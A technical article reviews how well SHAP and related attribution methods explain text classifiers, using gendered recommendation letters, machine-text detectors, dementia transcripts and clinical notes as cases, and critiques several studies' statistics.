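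Böck and colleagues asked people to judge explanations of a BERT model that detects counter speech, or replies that oppose hateful messages. They tested LIME, Integrated Gradients and an attention-based method, but not SHAP. Explanations helped participants guess the model's output but did not make them more confident. The model had classified all five texts in the guessing task correctly, so the study did not test whether a clear explanation helps people notice when a classifier has flagged a harmless comment for a bad reason.

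## Recommendation letters with the gendered words removed

SHAP easily picks out cue words such as insults and group names. To see how it assigns scores without them, researchers can remove these words from the texts and train a classifier on what remains. Alexander, Pal and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment in *Identifying and Mitigating Gender Cues in Academic Recommendation Letters*, with the applicant's gender as the label and words such as "he" and "she" as the cues.

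The team had 8,992 letters for applicants to an American anesthesiology training programme, 2,787 for women and 6,205 for men. With only the names replaced by placeholders, a fine-tuned DistilBERT predicted gender with an accuracy of 0.999. The team then used two public lists of gendered words to replace every male word with its female counterpart, such as "he" with "she" and "father" with "mother", so that every letter read as if it described a woman. They did not use neutral words such as "they" because these would have broken the grammar. They then trained new models on the altered letters, including Llama 2, a language model from Meta with 7 billion parameters.

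| Model | Accuracy | Women's letters recognised | Men's letters recognised | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | 0.633 | 0.403 | 0.740 | 0.577 |
| RoBERTa | 0.610 | 0.397 | 0.703 | 0.553 |
| Llama 2 | 0.612 | 0.444 | 0.682 | 0.561 |

A group's F1 score combines the share of its letters that a model labels correctly with the share of letters given that group's label that belong to it. Macro F1 averages the scores for women and men, so the larger group doesn't dominate.

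### How far above chance?

The paper describes an accuracy of 63% as well above chance. But 69% of the letters are for men, so a program that always answered "male" would be more accurate than any of the three models.

Macro recall, the average of the recognition rates for women's and men's letters, is a fairer measure because it is 0.5 for any guess that ignores the letter. DistilBERT reached 0.57. It labelled 40% of the women's letters "female", but also 26% of the men's. With about 900 letters in the test set, the standard error is roughly 0.017, so 0.57 is about four standard errors above 0.5. The altered letters therefore contain a faint trace of the applicant's gender.

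The abstract reports a top accuracy of 68%, but the highest accuracy in the tables for these letters is 63.3%. The only accuracies near 68% are Llama 2's in a later test, where it answered "male" almost every time.

### From single letters to a list of words

SHAP explains one prediction at a time. To rank words across the whole collection, Alexander and colleagues averaged each word's SHAP scores across the letters, leaving out words that appeared fewer than 20 times. They used all the letters for DistilBERT and RoBERTa and a random 100 for Llama 2. They then took the ten nouns, ten verbs and ten adjectives that pointed most strongly to women, and did the same for men. The words for women included "humanitarian", "delightful", "wonderful" and "children". Those for men included "respectful", "military", "combat" and "humble".

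Averaging scores across letters and sorting the words can produce what looks like a list of cue words, even if no letter contains a word that decides the prediction. Suppose 1,000 words have no effect on average, and each word's score varies from letter to letter with a standard deviation of 0.02. Its average over 20 letters would have a standard deviation of about 0.0045, so the ten highest of the 1,000 averages would lie above roughly 0.01 by chance. Readers who know the usual stereotypes could probably find a meaning in several of those ten words.

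Averaging also brings out effects that are real but too small to matter in any one letter. A word that shifts the probability by 0.01 in each of 500 letters can rank above a word with strong effects in opposite directions that cancel out. The listed words may also be rare. If 60 words each appear in 1% of the letters, independently of one another, 55% of the letters contain none of them, and the list is no help in explaining the predictions for those letters.

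Adding up the scores instead of averaging them causes a different problem. Mor, Belinkov and Kimelfeld (2023) point out in *Accelerating the Global Aggregation of Local Explanations* that sums favour frequent words such as "the", which collect a large total from many noisy scores, while averages favour rare words that matter in only a few texts. The minimum of 20 appearances reduces the bias towards rare words but doesn't remove it. Mor and colleagues test a list by deleting its words from every text and averaging the fall in predicted probability over all texts, including those that contain none of the words, so a list of rare words does badly even if it looks sensible.

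Readers also can't tell from a list without numbers how large the scores are. *Explainable Collaborative Problem Solving Diagnosis with BERT using SHAP* (Wong, Bulathwela and Cukurova, 2025) averaged SHAP scores for a BERT model that classified the mood of students' remarks during group work. For negative mood, "huh" averaged 0.78 and "wah" 0.76. For positive mood, no word averaged more than 0.07 in either direction, yet the list was just as easy to read, with "congratulations", "great", "supportive" and "team" on the positive side. Only 8 of the 306 test remarks were labelled positive, so the model's probability for that label was probably near zero most of the time, which would leave little credit to divide among the words.

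Wong and colleagues computed SHAP only on test data, because scores on training data can reflect memorised patterns that don't hold for new texts. About four fifths of the letters used for the DistilBERT and RoBERTa word lists came from the training set. This is a serious concern for models that do only slightly better than guessing on new letters. Some of the top words may have helped them memorise particular letters and have nothing to do with how people write about women and men.

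### Masking the list

Alexander and colleagues tested their list by replacing its words with the mask token, or with the unknown-word token for Llama 2, and retraining all three models. They did the same with a second list, made with TF-IDF, a formula that finds words typical of one group of texts without using a classifier. Each list had up to 60 words.

| Model | Measure | Before masking | SHAP words masked | TF-IDF words masked |
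|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | Macro F1 | 0.577 | 0.550 | 0.563 |
| | Macro recall | 0.573 | 0.560 | 0.570 |
| RoBERTa | Macro F1 | 0.553 | 0.550 | 0.530 |
| | Macro recall | 0.550 | 0.570 | 0.540 |
| Llama 2 | Macro F1 | 0.561 | 0.408 | 0.407 |
| | Macro recall | 0.563 | 0.500 | 0.497 |

Masking the SHAP words lowered DistilBERT's macro F1 by 0.027 and RoBERTa's by 0.003, while RoBERTa's macro recall rose. The paper gives no margins of error. With about 900 test letters, a change of 0.01 or 0.02 could easily come from the choice of test letters or from randomness in training.

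After masking, Llama 2 had an accuracy of 0.690, a macro recall of 0.500 and a macro F1 of 0.408, exactly the scores of a program that always answers "male". The two smaller models still found a little signal in letters masked in the same way, so the most likely explanation for Llama 2's apparently larger drop in performance is that its training failed.

Alexander and colleagues conclude that the models relied heavily on the masked implicit cues. That is hard to reconcile with a loss of 0.003 for RoBERTa. The signal may be spread over many other words, as in the example of forty weak words, so that masking 60 words leaves most of it in place. Otherwise, the SHAP list missed the words that mattered.

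### Why retraining can't settle the question

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, introduced the practice of removing the top-ranked features and retraining. They retrained because, in ordinary deletion tests, a model can fail on an altered input just because it has never seen anything like it. When they blanked out a random 90% of each image, a standard classifier's accuracy fell from 77% to 0.5%, but a new model trained on images altered in this way reached 64%.

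Retraining solves that problem, but the test then examines a different model from the one SHAP explained. Suppose the first DistilBERT relied on "humanitarian" alone and SHAP correctly ranked it first. Once the word is masked, a new model can learn to use "volunteer" or "overseas" instead and perform almost as well. Performance would also hardly change if SHAP had listed 60 words that the first model didn't use, so the test can give the same result for a faithful list and a useless one.

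Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this limit. If performance drops by more than it does after random removal, the removed features were probably informative. If it doesn't drop, they may have been irrelevant, or other features may carry the same information. Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021) write in *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP* that the faithfulness of the explanation is then unknown. Their example is "The movie is great. I really liked it.", where masking "great" leaves "liked" for the new model to use.

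Their remedy is to compute new scores after each round of retraining and mask the new top words before the next. If the retrained model relies on "liked" instead of "great", a faithful method will rank "liked" near the top in the next round. They tried this on RoBERTa with three gradient-based attribution methods but not with SHAP, because they thought recomputing it for every text in every round would take too much compute.

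*Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme*, by Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2025), traces the problem to a difference between what a model has learned and what its data contain. Attribution scores describe only what the model has learned. A retrained model can use any remaining information, including information the first model didn't use, so the test can make a good explanation look bad.

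A faithfulness test should therefore keep the original model. Alexander and colleagues could have masked the 60 words in the test letters, run the first DistilBERT again, and compared the result with masking 60 other words of similar frequency. Unfamiliar gaps in the text would still be a problem, but they would affect both sets of words. In *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023) reduce the problem further by masking random shares of the words during fine-tuning, so that the model has already been trained on text with gaps before the test.

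Retraining does work for measuring how much information about gender a new model can still learn from the letters, which was the main interest of Alexander and colleagues. Masking 60 words removed little of that information.

### Many weak signals or a hidden cue?

Tests on single words give some evidence about the original classifier. Alexander and colleagues took letters that DistilBERT had classified correctly before the masking and wrongly after it. They then masked one word at a time and counted how often the prediction changed. Masking "leadership" changed it from male to female about nine times and from female to male three times, so they read the word as a male cue. But their TF-IDF table lists "leadership" among the nouns more typical of women's letters.

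In the flip table for TF-IDF words, the direction of the flips matches the gender in the TF-IDF lists for six of the ten entries, about as many as expected by chance. A classifier can use a word in a way that its frequency doesn't suggest, but these counts are too small to show that this one did.

A stronger hint comes from sorting the sentences of all the letters into 251 topics. A simple classifier that used only which topics each letter touched on reached a macro F1 of 0.55, about the same as RoBERTa with the full text. This fits a signal spread over the subject matter of the letters. If a letter describes volunteer work abroad, masking "humanitarian" leaves the rest of the description in place.

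Research on résumés supports the same reading. Parasurama and Sedoc (2021), in *Degendering Resumes for Fair Algorithmic Resume Screening*, removed names, gendered words and hobbies from the résumés of applicants to eight American IT firms. They trained BigBird, a transformer for long documents, to predict gender and combined its SHAP scores into one list. Then they deleted the top words from the test résumés and ran the same model without retraining it. They measured its performance by AUROC, the probability that the model correctly orders a random pair of résumés, one from each gender, which is 0.5 for guessing.

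| Top words deleted | AUROC |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.82 |
| 100 | 0.81 |
| 1,000 | 0.78 |
| 10,000 | 0.72 |
| 20,000 | 0.64 |
| 40,000 | 0.54 |

The top of the list includes "eagle", "scout", "ballet" and "wellesley" (a women's college). Any of these words may well determine the prediction for a résumé that contains it. But deleting the top 100 words lowered the AUROC by only 0.01, presumably because few résumés contain any of them. Most of the signal came from thousands of words further down the list.

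Parasurama and Sedoc did not compare these deletions with random ones, and a résumé without any of 40,000 different words has little text left. The same deletions also made a second model useless for predicting whether applicants got a callback. The last rows of the table may therefore reflect damage to the text. The first 10,000 deletions are better evidence, because the callback model still worked after about that many.

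A few words can still reveal gender after the obvious cues are removed. Leininger, Veit and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?*, had language models write German résumés from the same 30 applicant profiles under male and female names. They then removed the names and neutralised gendered word forms. On GPT-4o-mini's résumés, a simple classifier that used about five words on average still identified the gender of the removed name with an accuracy of 0.825. On résumés by Google's Gemini, it reached 0.877 with about seven words. Half of the names were female, so guessing would give 0.5.

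The most useful word was "Fachkraft", a neutral German term for a specialist, which indicated a woman. GPT-4o-mini's résumés more often used "Fachmann", the traditional male form, for men. The neutralising step replaced "Fachmann" with a combined form for both genders, but the choice between that form and "Fachkraft" still revealed the gender. A classifier trained on these résumés would have a real cue word, and a good SHAP map should concentrate on it.

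The recommendation letters probably contain no such cue word. If one appeared in most of them, the three models should have done much better than they did. Many different people wrote the letters, whereas a single language model has fixed habits of wording, which also matter for detectors of machine-written text.

Repeated rounds of word removal can help distinguish a hidden cue from a diffuse signal. *How Gender Debiasing Affects Internal Model Representations, and Why It Matters* (2022) describes this procedure for short biographies. After the researchers removed explicitly gendered words, a small classifier could still predict the person's gender from the model's internal representations with 68.8% accuracy, down from 90.7%. They then trained a simple model on the remaining words, removed the ten most predictive words for each gender, and repeated the process. Performance should drop sharply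 once a round removes a hidden cue, but if the signal is diffuse, it should fall slowly, as it did for the résumés from the IT firms.

### Signs of dementia in transcribed speech

When no word stands out, one can also check whether a second attribution method picks the same words. Ranjbar-Noiey and Parde (2026), in *Behind the [MASK]*, made this comparison on a BERT model that detects dementia from transcripts of people describing a standard drawing of a kitchen in which a child reaches for a cookie jar. The model receives each transcript inside a short template and fills in a blank where the diagnosis belongs. Its accuracy was 0.83 on 48 test transcripts, half of them from people with dementia.

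The researchers explained the model with Integrated Gradients and Partition SHAP, limiting SHAP to 500 model calls per transcript, and averaged the scores for each word. Both methods highlighted words describing the picture, such as "reach" and "cookies", and small conversational words. "Well" was a top word for both methods and pointed towards dementia, while "oh" was a top word only for SHAP.

The methods agreed much less on individual words. Of the 20 words at the top of the Integrated Gradients lists, 11 pointed in the same direction under SHAP, when about 10 would by chance. The rank correlation was 0.36, which could easily arise by chance with 20 words. "Cookies" pointed towards dementia under Integrated Gradients and away from it under SHAP.

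Some of the disagreement may come from the setup. The Integrated Gradients scores are averages over five separately trained models, but the SHAP scores come from only one of the five. "Okay", the word with the largest average under Integrated Gradients (−0.52), had a standard deviation of 0.37 between training runs. Many SHAP scores also probably belong to unsplit groups of words because of the limit of 500 calls. This might help explain why "dry" pointed towards dementia (0.045) and "drying" away from it (−0.016), although the model may also treat the two words differently.

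Ranjbar-Noiey and Parde ran deletion tests only for Integrated Gradients. Masking the 5% of words that pointed most strongly towards dementia lowered its predicted probability by 0.008, compared with 0.026 for an ordinary BERT classifier trained on the same data. When they restored the top words to masked transcripts, the probability of dementia fell by 0.019, although it should have risen. They suggest that the model may rely on interactions between the transcript and the template that no individual word can represent.

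## Detectors of machine-written text: style without a telling word

A detector of machine-written text is a classifier that estimates whether a person or a language model wrote a text. Schools and publishers use detectors to check essays and articles, and a false alarm can lead to an unjust accusation, so the people affected have good reason to ask for an explanation. A SHAP map of a detector's output is harder for readers to judge than one of a film review, because they know that "boring" counts against a film, but hardly anyone knows which words suggest that a language model wrote a text.

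### Where the signal lies

Language models mostly use the same words as people, but they differ in how often they use them, which phrases they favour and how regular their texts are. Suppose a language model uses a word 1.2 times as often as people do. One occurrence then raises the log-odds of "machine" by ln 1.2, or about 0.18, which moves a probability of 0.50 to only 0.55. Twenty-five such words, if each counts independently, raise it from 0.50 to 0.99. A faithful SHAP map colours each of these words only faintly, as in the example of forty weak words.

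Regularity is even harder to attribute to single words. Pudasaini, Lillis and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails*, measured it in two large collections of human and machine texts. In PAN CLEF, which contains essays, news and fiction, the standard deviation of sentence length within a text averaged 14.7 words for human authors and 8.6 for language models. In COLING, which draws on sources such as Wikipedia, Reddit and research papers, the averages were 8.9 and 7.9.

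A word map cannot easily show that the sentences in a text are of similar length. Masking a word leaves a placeholder in its position, so the sentence length stays the same. Masking a full stop changes the rhythm by joining two sentences, but a reader who saw a red full stop would be unlikely to guess why it was red.

Pudasaini and colleagues avoided this problem by training simple classifiers on 30 measurements per text and applying SHAP to the measurements instead of the tokens. A signal spread across a whole text then becomes a single readable score, such as the one for the number of paragraphs. But the most influential measurements differed between the collections. The variety of parts of speech dominated in PAN CLEF, while the number of paragraphs came first in COLING, followed by how far a compression program could shrink the text.

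The paragraph count also helps explain many false alarms. A classifier trained on COLING flagged 2,753 of the 3,720 human texts in its test set as machine-written. The median number of paragraphs was 1 in the human texts it flagged and 17 in those it passed. Pudasaini and colleagues point out that paragraph count is a feature of formatting rather than language.

Cues of this kind often fail on new material. One classifier trained on PAN CLEF had an F1 score of 0.97 there and 0.67 on COLING. Stowe and Patil compared 15 detection models in *Spotlights and Blindspots* and found that none excelled in all areas. An explanation of one detector therefore describes that detector and its training data, and may reveal little about machine writing in general.

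### Three detectors and three kinds of explanation

*An Evaluation of Explanation Methods for Black-Box Detectors of Machine-Generated Text* (Schoenegger, Xia and Roth, 2024) reports the first systematic test of explanations for such detectors. The test used 305 answers to questions, 153 by people and 152 by ChatGPT, each 50 to 150 words long. It excluded two groups of questions because leftovers from web pages gave away the human answers.

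Two of the three detectors are fine-tuned versions of RoBERTa-base. The ChatGPT detector was trained on texts from the same collection as the test texts, and it classified 99% of the test texts correctly. The GPT-2 detector was trained to recognise the output of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, but it still classified 92% correctly.

DetectGPT works without labelled examples. It makes several slightly altered copies of a text and checks whether a language model assigns the original a higher probability than the copies, as is typical of machine-written text. To save time, the researchers ran it with a small language model and five copies instead of 100. It classified 74% of the texts correctly, and its output varied from run to run.

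The team explained each detector with SHAP, LIME and Anchor. They ran SHAP's Partition explainer with its default settings, which limit it to 500 model calls. At that limit, an even split of a 128-token text would stop at groups of four to eight tokens. As a result, many scores belong to short phrases rather than single words. LIME displayed the ten most influential words. Anchor produces a rule, a set of words whose presence keeps the verdict the same in most altered versions of the text. The researchers set "most" at 75% because Anchor often failed to finish within an hour at its default settings.

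### Finding the right passage

To create texts with a known ground truth, Schoenegger and colleagues combined random sentences from human and machine answers. Whether a detector labelled such a text "human" or "machine", the token with the highest score for that label should come from a sentence with the same source. The table shows how often this happened.

| Detector | SHAP | LIME | Anchor | Random scores |
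|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT detector (RoBERTa) | 81.2% | 60.5% | 68.1% | 63.5% |
| GPT-2 detector (RoBERTa) | 63.1% | 40.2% | 49.2% | 48.4% |
| DetectGPT | 63.5% | 63.1% | 59.6% | 57.7% |
| Average | 69.2% | 54.6% | 58.9% | 56.5% |

Random scores exceed 50% if a detector tends to predict the source that supplied more of the text. On the two RoBERTa detectors, SHAP beat random scores by 18 and 15 points, and no other method beat them by more than 5. On DetectGPT, SHAP beat random scores by only 6 points.

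The test assumes that a detector labels a text "machine" because of its machine-written sentences. That is reasonable for an accurate detector on ordinary texts, but these texts were strings of unrelated sentences. The GPT-2 detector's labels matched the source of only 48.4% of the text on average, so they may have depended on something else, such as the abrupt changes of topic. In that case, some of SHAP's apparent errors would correctly describe the detector's behavior.

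Another test used more natural texts. The researchers deleted tokens from the end of an answer, one at a time, and had a language model write a new ending until the detector changed its verdict. They kept only texts that retained at least half of the original. Because the beginning was unchanged, the new ending should on average score higher for the new verdict than the beginning.

For the GPT-2 detector, SHAP's scores met this expectation in 97% of the texts that had changed from "human" to "machine" and in 88% of those that had changed from "machine" to "human". LIME's scores did so in 79% and 56%. For the ChatGPT detector, nearly all the changes were from "machine" to "human", and the figures were 93% for SHAP and 52% for LIME.

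SHAP therefore seems good at finding the passage that influences a RoBERTa detector. These tests suit the Partition explainer, which scores groups of neighbouring tokens before it splits them. The tests don't show whether the word SHAP shades darkest within the passage has more influence than the words around it.

### Stable scores

Schoenegger and colleagues also checked whether the explanations stayed the same when nothing important had changed. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance.

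Across five runs on the same text, SHAP's explanations of the RoBERTa detectors were identical, giving an alpha of 1, while LIME's alpha was 0.18 on the ChatGPT detector and 0.20 on the GPT-2 detector. LIME draws new random masks on every run, whereas SHAP's Partition explainer reuses the same tree and masks. SHAP's perfect agreement therefore results from its procedure and is not evidence that its scores are right, since a method that always gave the top score to the first word would also reach 1.

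A more informative test is to make small changes to the text. The team replaced one random token with new words from a language model and kept only versions that left the detector's classification unchanged. SHAP's alpha was 0.90 for the ChatGPT detector and 0.81 for the GPT-2 detector, compared with 0.48 and 0.44 for LIME. On DetectGPT, SHAP's alpha was only 0.08 in both tests. Any explanation that relies on small differences in a detector's output will change from run to run if that output does.

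### Ten masked words

The researchers took texts that a detector had classified correctly, masked the ten highest-ranked tokens in each, and ran the detector again. SHAP did far less well on this test, which measured how far accuracy fell, averaged over the three detectors.

| Tokens masked | Fall in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Ten random tokens | 51.2 |
| SHAP's top ten | 50.4 |
| LIME's top ten | 46.9 |
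| Up to ten from Anchor's rule | 28.3 |

Masking SHAP's top words did no more damage than masking words at random. This may be because the signal is spread so evenly that no ten words matter more than any other ten. But in that case, masking a tenth of a text should remove only about a tenth of the evidence, which would rarely overturn a confident prediction.

The mask tokens themselves probably influenced the detectors. Half of the test texts were human-written and half were machine-written, so if ten masks made a detector give every text the same label, it would lose about half of its correct verdicts, which is close to the observed fall. This effect would also cast doubt on SHAP's scores, which come from texts with many more than ten masks. The researchers tried other ways of altering the texts, but none worked equally well for all three detectors.

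The paper breaks down the other tests by detector but gives only averages across detectors for this one. Those averages still limit how well SHAP can have done on the RoBERTa detectors. If it had beaten random masking by 10 points on both, it would have had to fall about 22 points short of random masking on DetectGPT. That is unlikely, because SHAP's scores for DetectGPT are mostly noise and should do about as well as random ones. SHAP therefore probably ranked single words little better than chance on the RoBERTa detectors too.

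Schoenegger and colleagues note that a method scores well on this test if it finds the words whose joint removal changes the prediction most, whereas Shapley values average a word's effect over many combinations of words. Even so, SHAP did well in deletion tests on film reviews, where a few words express much of the sentiment.

### Feeling helped and being helped

An explanation should let people predict how a detector will classify a new text. To test whether explanations do this, Schoenegger and colleagues recruited 36 students with a background in computer science, 27 of whom had never worked with explanation methods. Each participant saw one detector and one kind of explanation.

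In the experiment, participants first read a set of texts with the detector's verdicts, then predicted its verdicts on 18 other texts. Next, they saw explanations for the first set and predicted the verdicts on the same 18 texts again. Their task was to predict the detector's answer, even if they thought it was wrong.

The researchers paired each text in the first set with one in the second that had a similar explanation, so that participants had a fair chance of using what they had learned. If the texts had been chosen at random, what participants learned from one set might not have applied to the other.

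| Explanation | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.755 | 0.778 | 0.551 |
| Anchor | 0.694 | 0.699 | 1.000 |
| LIME | 0.741 | 0.644 | 0.006 |

Each method had 12 participants who made 18 predictions each, so SHAP's gain amounts to five more correct predictions out of 216, and LIME's loss to 21 fewer. SHAP helped most with the ChatGPT detector, where accuracy rose from 0.778 to 0.847, but this group had only four participants and the change was not significant (p = 0.227).

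During the third step, participants also rated each explanation from 1 to 5 on whether it showed why the detector had reached its verdict, whether it improved their understanding of how the detector worked, and whether it would help them predict the detector's behaviour. LIME received the highest average on all three (3.60, 3.37 and 3.31), even though its explanations made participants' predictions worse. SHAP received 3.06, 2.86 and 2.84, and Anchor came last.

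The researchers suspect that the length of the explanations played a part. LIME showed ten words, while SHAP coloured every word in the text. Ten highlighted words look like a clear reason and are easy to turn into a rule, but LIME's words were poor evidence about these detectors. On the stitched texts, its top word did worse than a random one for both RoBERTa detectors. The experiment can't confirm that length mattered, because no one saw a shortened SHAP map or a full LIME map.

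Schoenegger and colleagues also suggest that participants may have confused understanding the detector with understanding how human and machine texts differ. Their design makes this easy to do because the ChatGPT detector classified 99% of the texts correctly, so anyone who could recognise ChatGPT's style could predict the detector's verdicts without knowing how it worked. This may be why participants already predicted correctly about three quarters of the time before they saw an explanation.

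They attribute SHAP's small gain to the nature of the task. A reader can learn from a few maps that a sentiment classifier reacts to "wonderful", but it is much harder to learn subtle differences in word frequency and sentence construction from coloured words and apply them to a new text.

The study also had no group that repeated the predictions without seeing explanations, so tiredness or second thoughts may account for some of the changes. This matters less for comparing the methods, since participants assigned to the same detector saw the same texts. The significance test treats each participant's 18 predictions as independent, which makes the p-value for LIME somewhat too low. The participants were computer science students, not teachers or editors.

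Schoenegger and colleagues advise against showing these explanations to untrained users of detectors. But they recommend SHAP to researchers exploring a model or dataset, because it did best in most of the automated tests.

### RoBERTa detectors on local news

Morloher, Reschke and Mady (2026), in *Specificity Bias and the Wikipedia Paradox*, used SHAP in this exploratory way. They had three language models (Llama 3, Mistral and Gemma) each write an article for every headline in a set from HuffPost. They told the models to write in the plain style of a reporter for a neighbourhood app and to avoid typical AI words such as "delve". The test set contained 3,597 machine articles and the 1,199 human originals, all cut to about 150 words.

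The training data made a great difference. A RoBERTa detector trained on questions answered by people and ChatGPT flagged 520 of the 1,199 human articles (43%). Another RoBERTa detector, trained on a more varied collection, flagged only one human article, but at its default threshold it missed about half of the machine articles.

Morloher and colleagues applied the Partition explainer to 50 machine articles that the more cautious detector had flagged correctly. They combined the scores into one list, gave more weight to words that occurred in many texts, and compared the result with the matching human articles to filter out words that only reflected the topic. The top words included "If", "interested" and "questions". According to the team, these words come from closing lines such as "If you are interested, please reach out", which language models tend to add because their developers train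 them to be helpful assistants.

This finding is plausible, and readers could hardly have guessed it from a single map. None of the three words is suspicious by itself, but together they suggest a habit of phrasing. The cause is less certain. The instructions may have produced the habit, since a reporter for a neighbourhood app might well invite readers to get in touch, whereas the human articles were national news. Morloher and colleagues acknowledge this mismatch. "Sally" and "charity" were also prominent in the list, which suggests that 50 texts were too few to remove the influence of particular stories.

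### False alarms on Wikipedia

The detector that flagged 1 of 1,199 human-written news articles also flagged 339 of 2,000 human-written introductions to Wikipedia articles, or 17%. Morloher and colleagues propose that formal, factual prose has low "burstiness", meaning that sentence length and word choice vary little, and that this leads the detector to classify it as machine-written. They did not measure burstiness, but suggest comparing it between the 339 flagged introductions and the ones that passed.

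Their SHAP evidence is a few maps of flagged introductions. In the one they discuss, the words that pushed towards "machine" included "John", "original" and "an", each with a score of 0.0149. They read "John" as a factual name, "original" as a structural description and "an" as a grammatical marker. This reading would fit a detector that reacts to formal style.

"John", "original" and "an" may have equal scores because they stood close together in a group of tokens that the Partition explainer left unsplit. If so, the map shows only that a short passage raised the detector's score slightly, not that the detector reacts to names or articles. Either way, if the detector flags a writer's text, a score of 0.0149 for "an" gives the writer nothing to dispute.

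The training data may also explain why the introductions were flagged. The human texts in the cautious detector's training set came from Reddit, other web pages and answers to questions. If most of the formal prose in that set was machine-written, the detector could have learned to treat formality as a sign of machine writing. The unusual choice of human texts would then have caused the false alarms, and adding human-written reference works to the training data should reduce them.

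### Similar examples as evidence

In *ExaGPT*, Koike, Kaneko and colleagues (2025) tested how well different kinds of evidence help someone, such as a teacher, decide whether to believe a detector's verdict. Their detector, also called ExaGPT, splits a text into phrases of up to 20 tokens and, for each phrase, finds the ten most similar ones in a collection of human and machine texts. It labels the text machine-written if, on average across the phrases, most of these matches come from language models.

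ExaGPT also uses the neighbours as its explanation. For a passage from a book description that contains "The novel tells the story of a young", it showed similar passages about other books, nearly all machine-written. A reader can see that language models often use the phrase and that people sometimes do too. A SHAP map could colour the same phrase red, but it wouldn't show what the phrase has in common with other machine-written texts.

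Four people with a background in language technology judged whether 96 verdicts from each of four detectors were correct. Half of the verdicts were wrong, so guessing would give 50%. The participants were right in 61.5% of cases with ExaGPT's examples and 47.9% with SHAP maps of a RoBERTa detector. They were right in 57.3% with measures of how predictable each word is to a language model, and in 53.1% with phrases that a language model repeated when asked to continue the text.

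With the SHAP maps, these specialists did no better than chance. The advantage of examples is less certain. The difference of 13.6 points between two sets of 96 judgements is about 1.9 standard errors, just short of the usual threshold for significance. The participants also judged different texts for each detector, and some detectors' mistakes may be easier to recognise than others'. Koike and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not apply to ordinary users.

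Even with ExaGPT, people misjudged more than a third of the verdicts. ExaGPT's examples also depend on what is in the store, and it is less accurate when a text comes from a field or language model the store doesn't cover.

### How people read colour maps

Some of the difficulty arises when people look at the saliency map. Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues (2023), in *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations*, showed Wikipedia sentences with coloured words to 100 laypeople and asked them to rate from 1 to 7 how important a particular word had been to the model. The colours were random for 64 participants and came from SHAP scores for the other 36.

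A word's own colour had by far the strongest influence on the ratings, but the colours of neighbouring words also mattered. In the experiment with random colours, a strongly coloured word on the left made the next word seem more important if the two formed a phrase, as in "New York". A strongly coloured neighbour made an unrelated word seem less important. SHAP colours also produced both effects, but within a phrase the effect came from the neighbour on the right. Word length and capital letters also affected the ratings.

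Maps of detectors are probably more prone to such distortions than maps of film reviews. A small shift in perception hardly matters when one word is dark red and the rest are pale, but when forty words have nearly the same colour, a word's length or its neighbour's shade can decide which words a reader remembers as the reason for the verdict. Jacovi and colleagues did not compare concentrated and diffuse maps, so this remains to be tested.

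People also explain their own decisions about style differently from how attribution methods explain a model's. Bogaert, Escouflaire and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Variability in Text Classification*, had 42 French speakers sort short newspaper excerpts into news and opinion and highlight the passages that led to their decisions. The team then trained 100 versions of CamemBERT, a French relative of RoBERTa, that differed only in their random training settings. They explained the models' predictions on ten excerpts with layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the prediction back through the network and divides it among the tokens at each layer.

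The readers marked a few long passages, while the models' scores were spread over many separate tokens. In one opinion piece, readers mostly highlighted verbs that expressed a judgement, such as the French for "mock" and "retaliate". The models' highest scores fell on connecting words such as "however" and "because", and on the first and last tokens of sentences. The most important token also varied more among the models than among the readers.

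The study did not use SHAP, so some of the spread may come from its explanation method. Relevance propagation scores every token separately, whereas the Partition explainer often keeps phrases together, which should make its maps look a little more like human highlighting. But if a classifier relies on "however" and on where sentences begin and end, a faithful map will look unfamiliar to readers who rely on judgemental verbs.

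Bogaert and colleagues also sorted the models' scores into four levels of importance, choosing the cut-off points so that each level contained as many words as it did in the readers' highlighting. The resulting maps were easier to read and closer to the human ones, especially when they showed only the top level, although the models and their predictions had not changed. The study did not test whether such maps also help people predict a model's behaviour. LIME's ten-word explanations were similarly tidy, but the students who liked them best made worse predictions after seeing them.

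## Clinical notes and court judgments: scoring phrases and sentences instead of words

SHAP often gives each word little credit when explaining a detector's output because style is spread across the whole text. In a hospital note or court judgment, length can also spread credit thinly, even when the text contains explicit evidence.

In a longer text, more words share the difference between the prediction and the baseline. If the probability rises from a baseline of 0.5 to 0.9, the average SHAP score is 0.02 per token in a 20-token sentence and 0.001 in a 400-token note. Credit can still be concentrated in a long text, because a word that decides the label by itself gets the whole 0.4. But long texts tend to repeat evidence. A doctor may mention a kidney stone in the history, the scan results and the discharge plan, and each mention gets only part of the credit.

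### Four hundred tokens and five hundred calls

A 400-token note has more than 10^120 subsets of tokens, and SHAP's default for text allows 500 model calls. SHAP's *Permutation explainer* adds the tokens one at a time in a random order and then again in reverse, which takes about 800 calls per round.

If the Partition explainer split the note evenly, it would stop at groups of about 12 to 25 tokens. Even if it concentrated on the part containing a strong word, isolating that word would take about 1,000 calls, so the word's neighbours would receive some of its credit.

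With Kernel SHAP, too few model calls make the scores unstable instead. Yang, Yin and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Shapley Values Estimation by Amortization for Text Classification*, explained a BERT classifier's predictions on restaurant reviews several times with different random masks. With 200 masked copies per review, two runs shared on average only 1.1 of their five top tokens. They shared 2.5 with 2,000 copies and 3.7 with 8,000, which took about two minutes per review on a powerful graphics processor. The rankings agreed less as texts got longer, and the decline was already clear at 20 tokens.

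### Hospital discharge summaries

Miok, Klemen and colleagues (2025), in *Challenges in Explaining Pretrained Clinical Text Classifiers*, describe what can go wrong with word scores on medical text. They fine-tuned ModernBERT on discharge summaries of patients with kidney stones to predict whether a hospital stay was longer than the median. Their dataset had 467 summaries, which they cut off at 1,024 tokens. The paper criticises both LIME and SHAP, but all three of its demonstrations use LIME.

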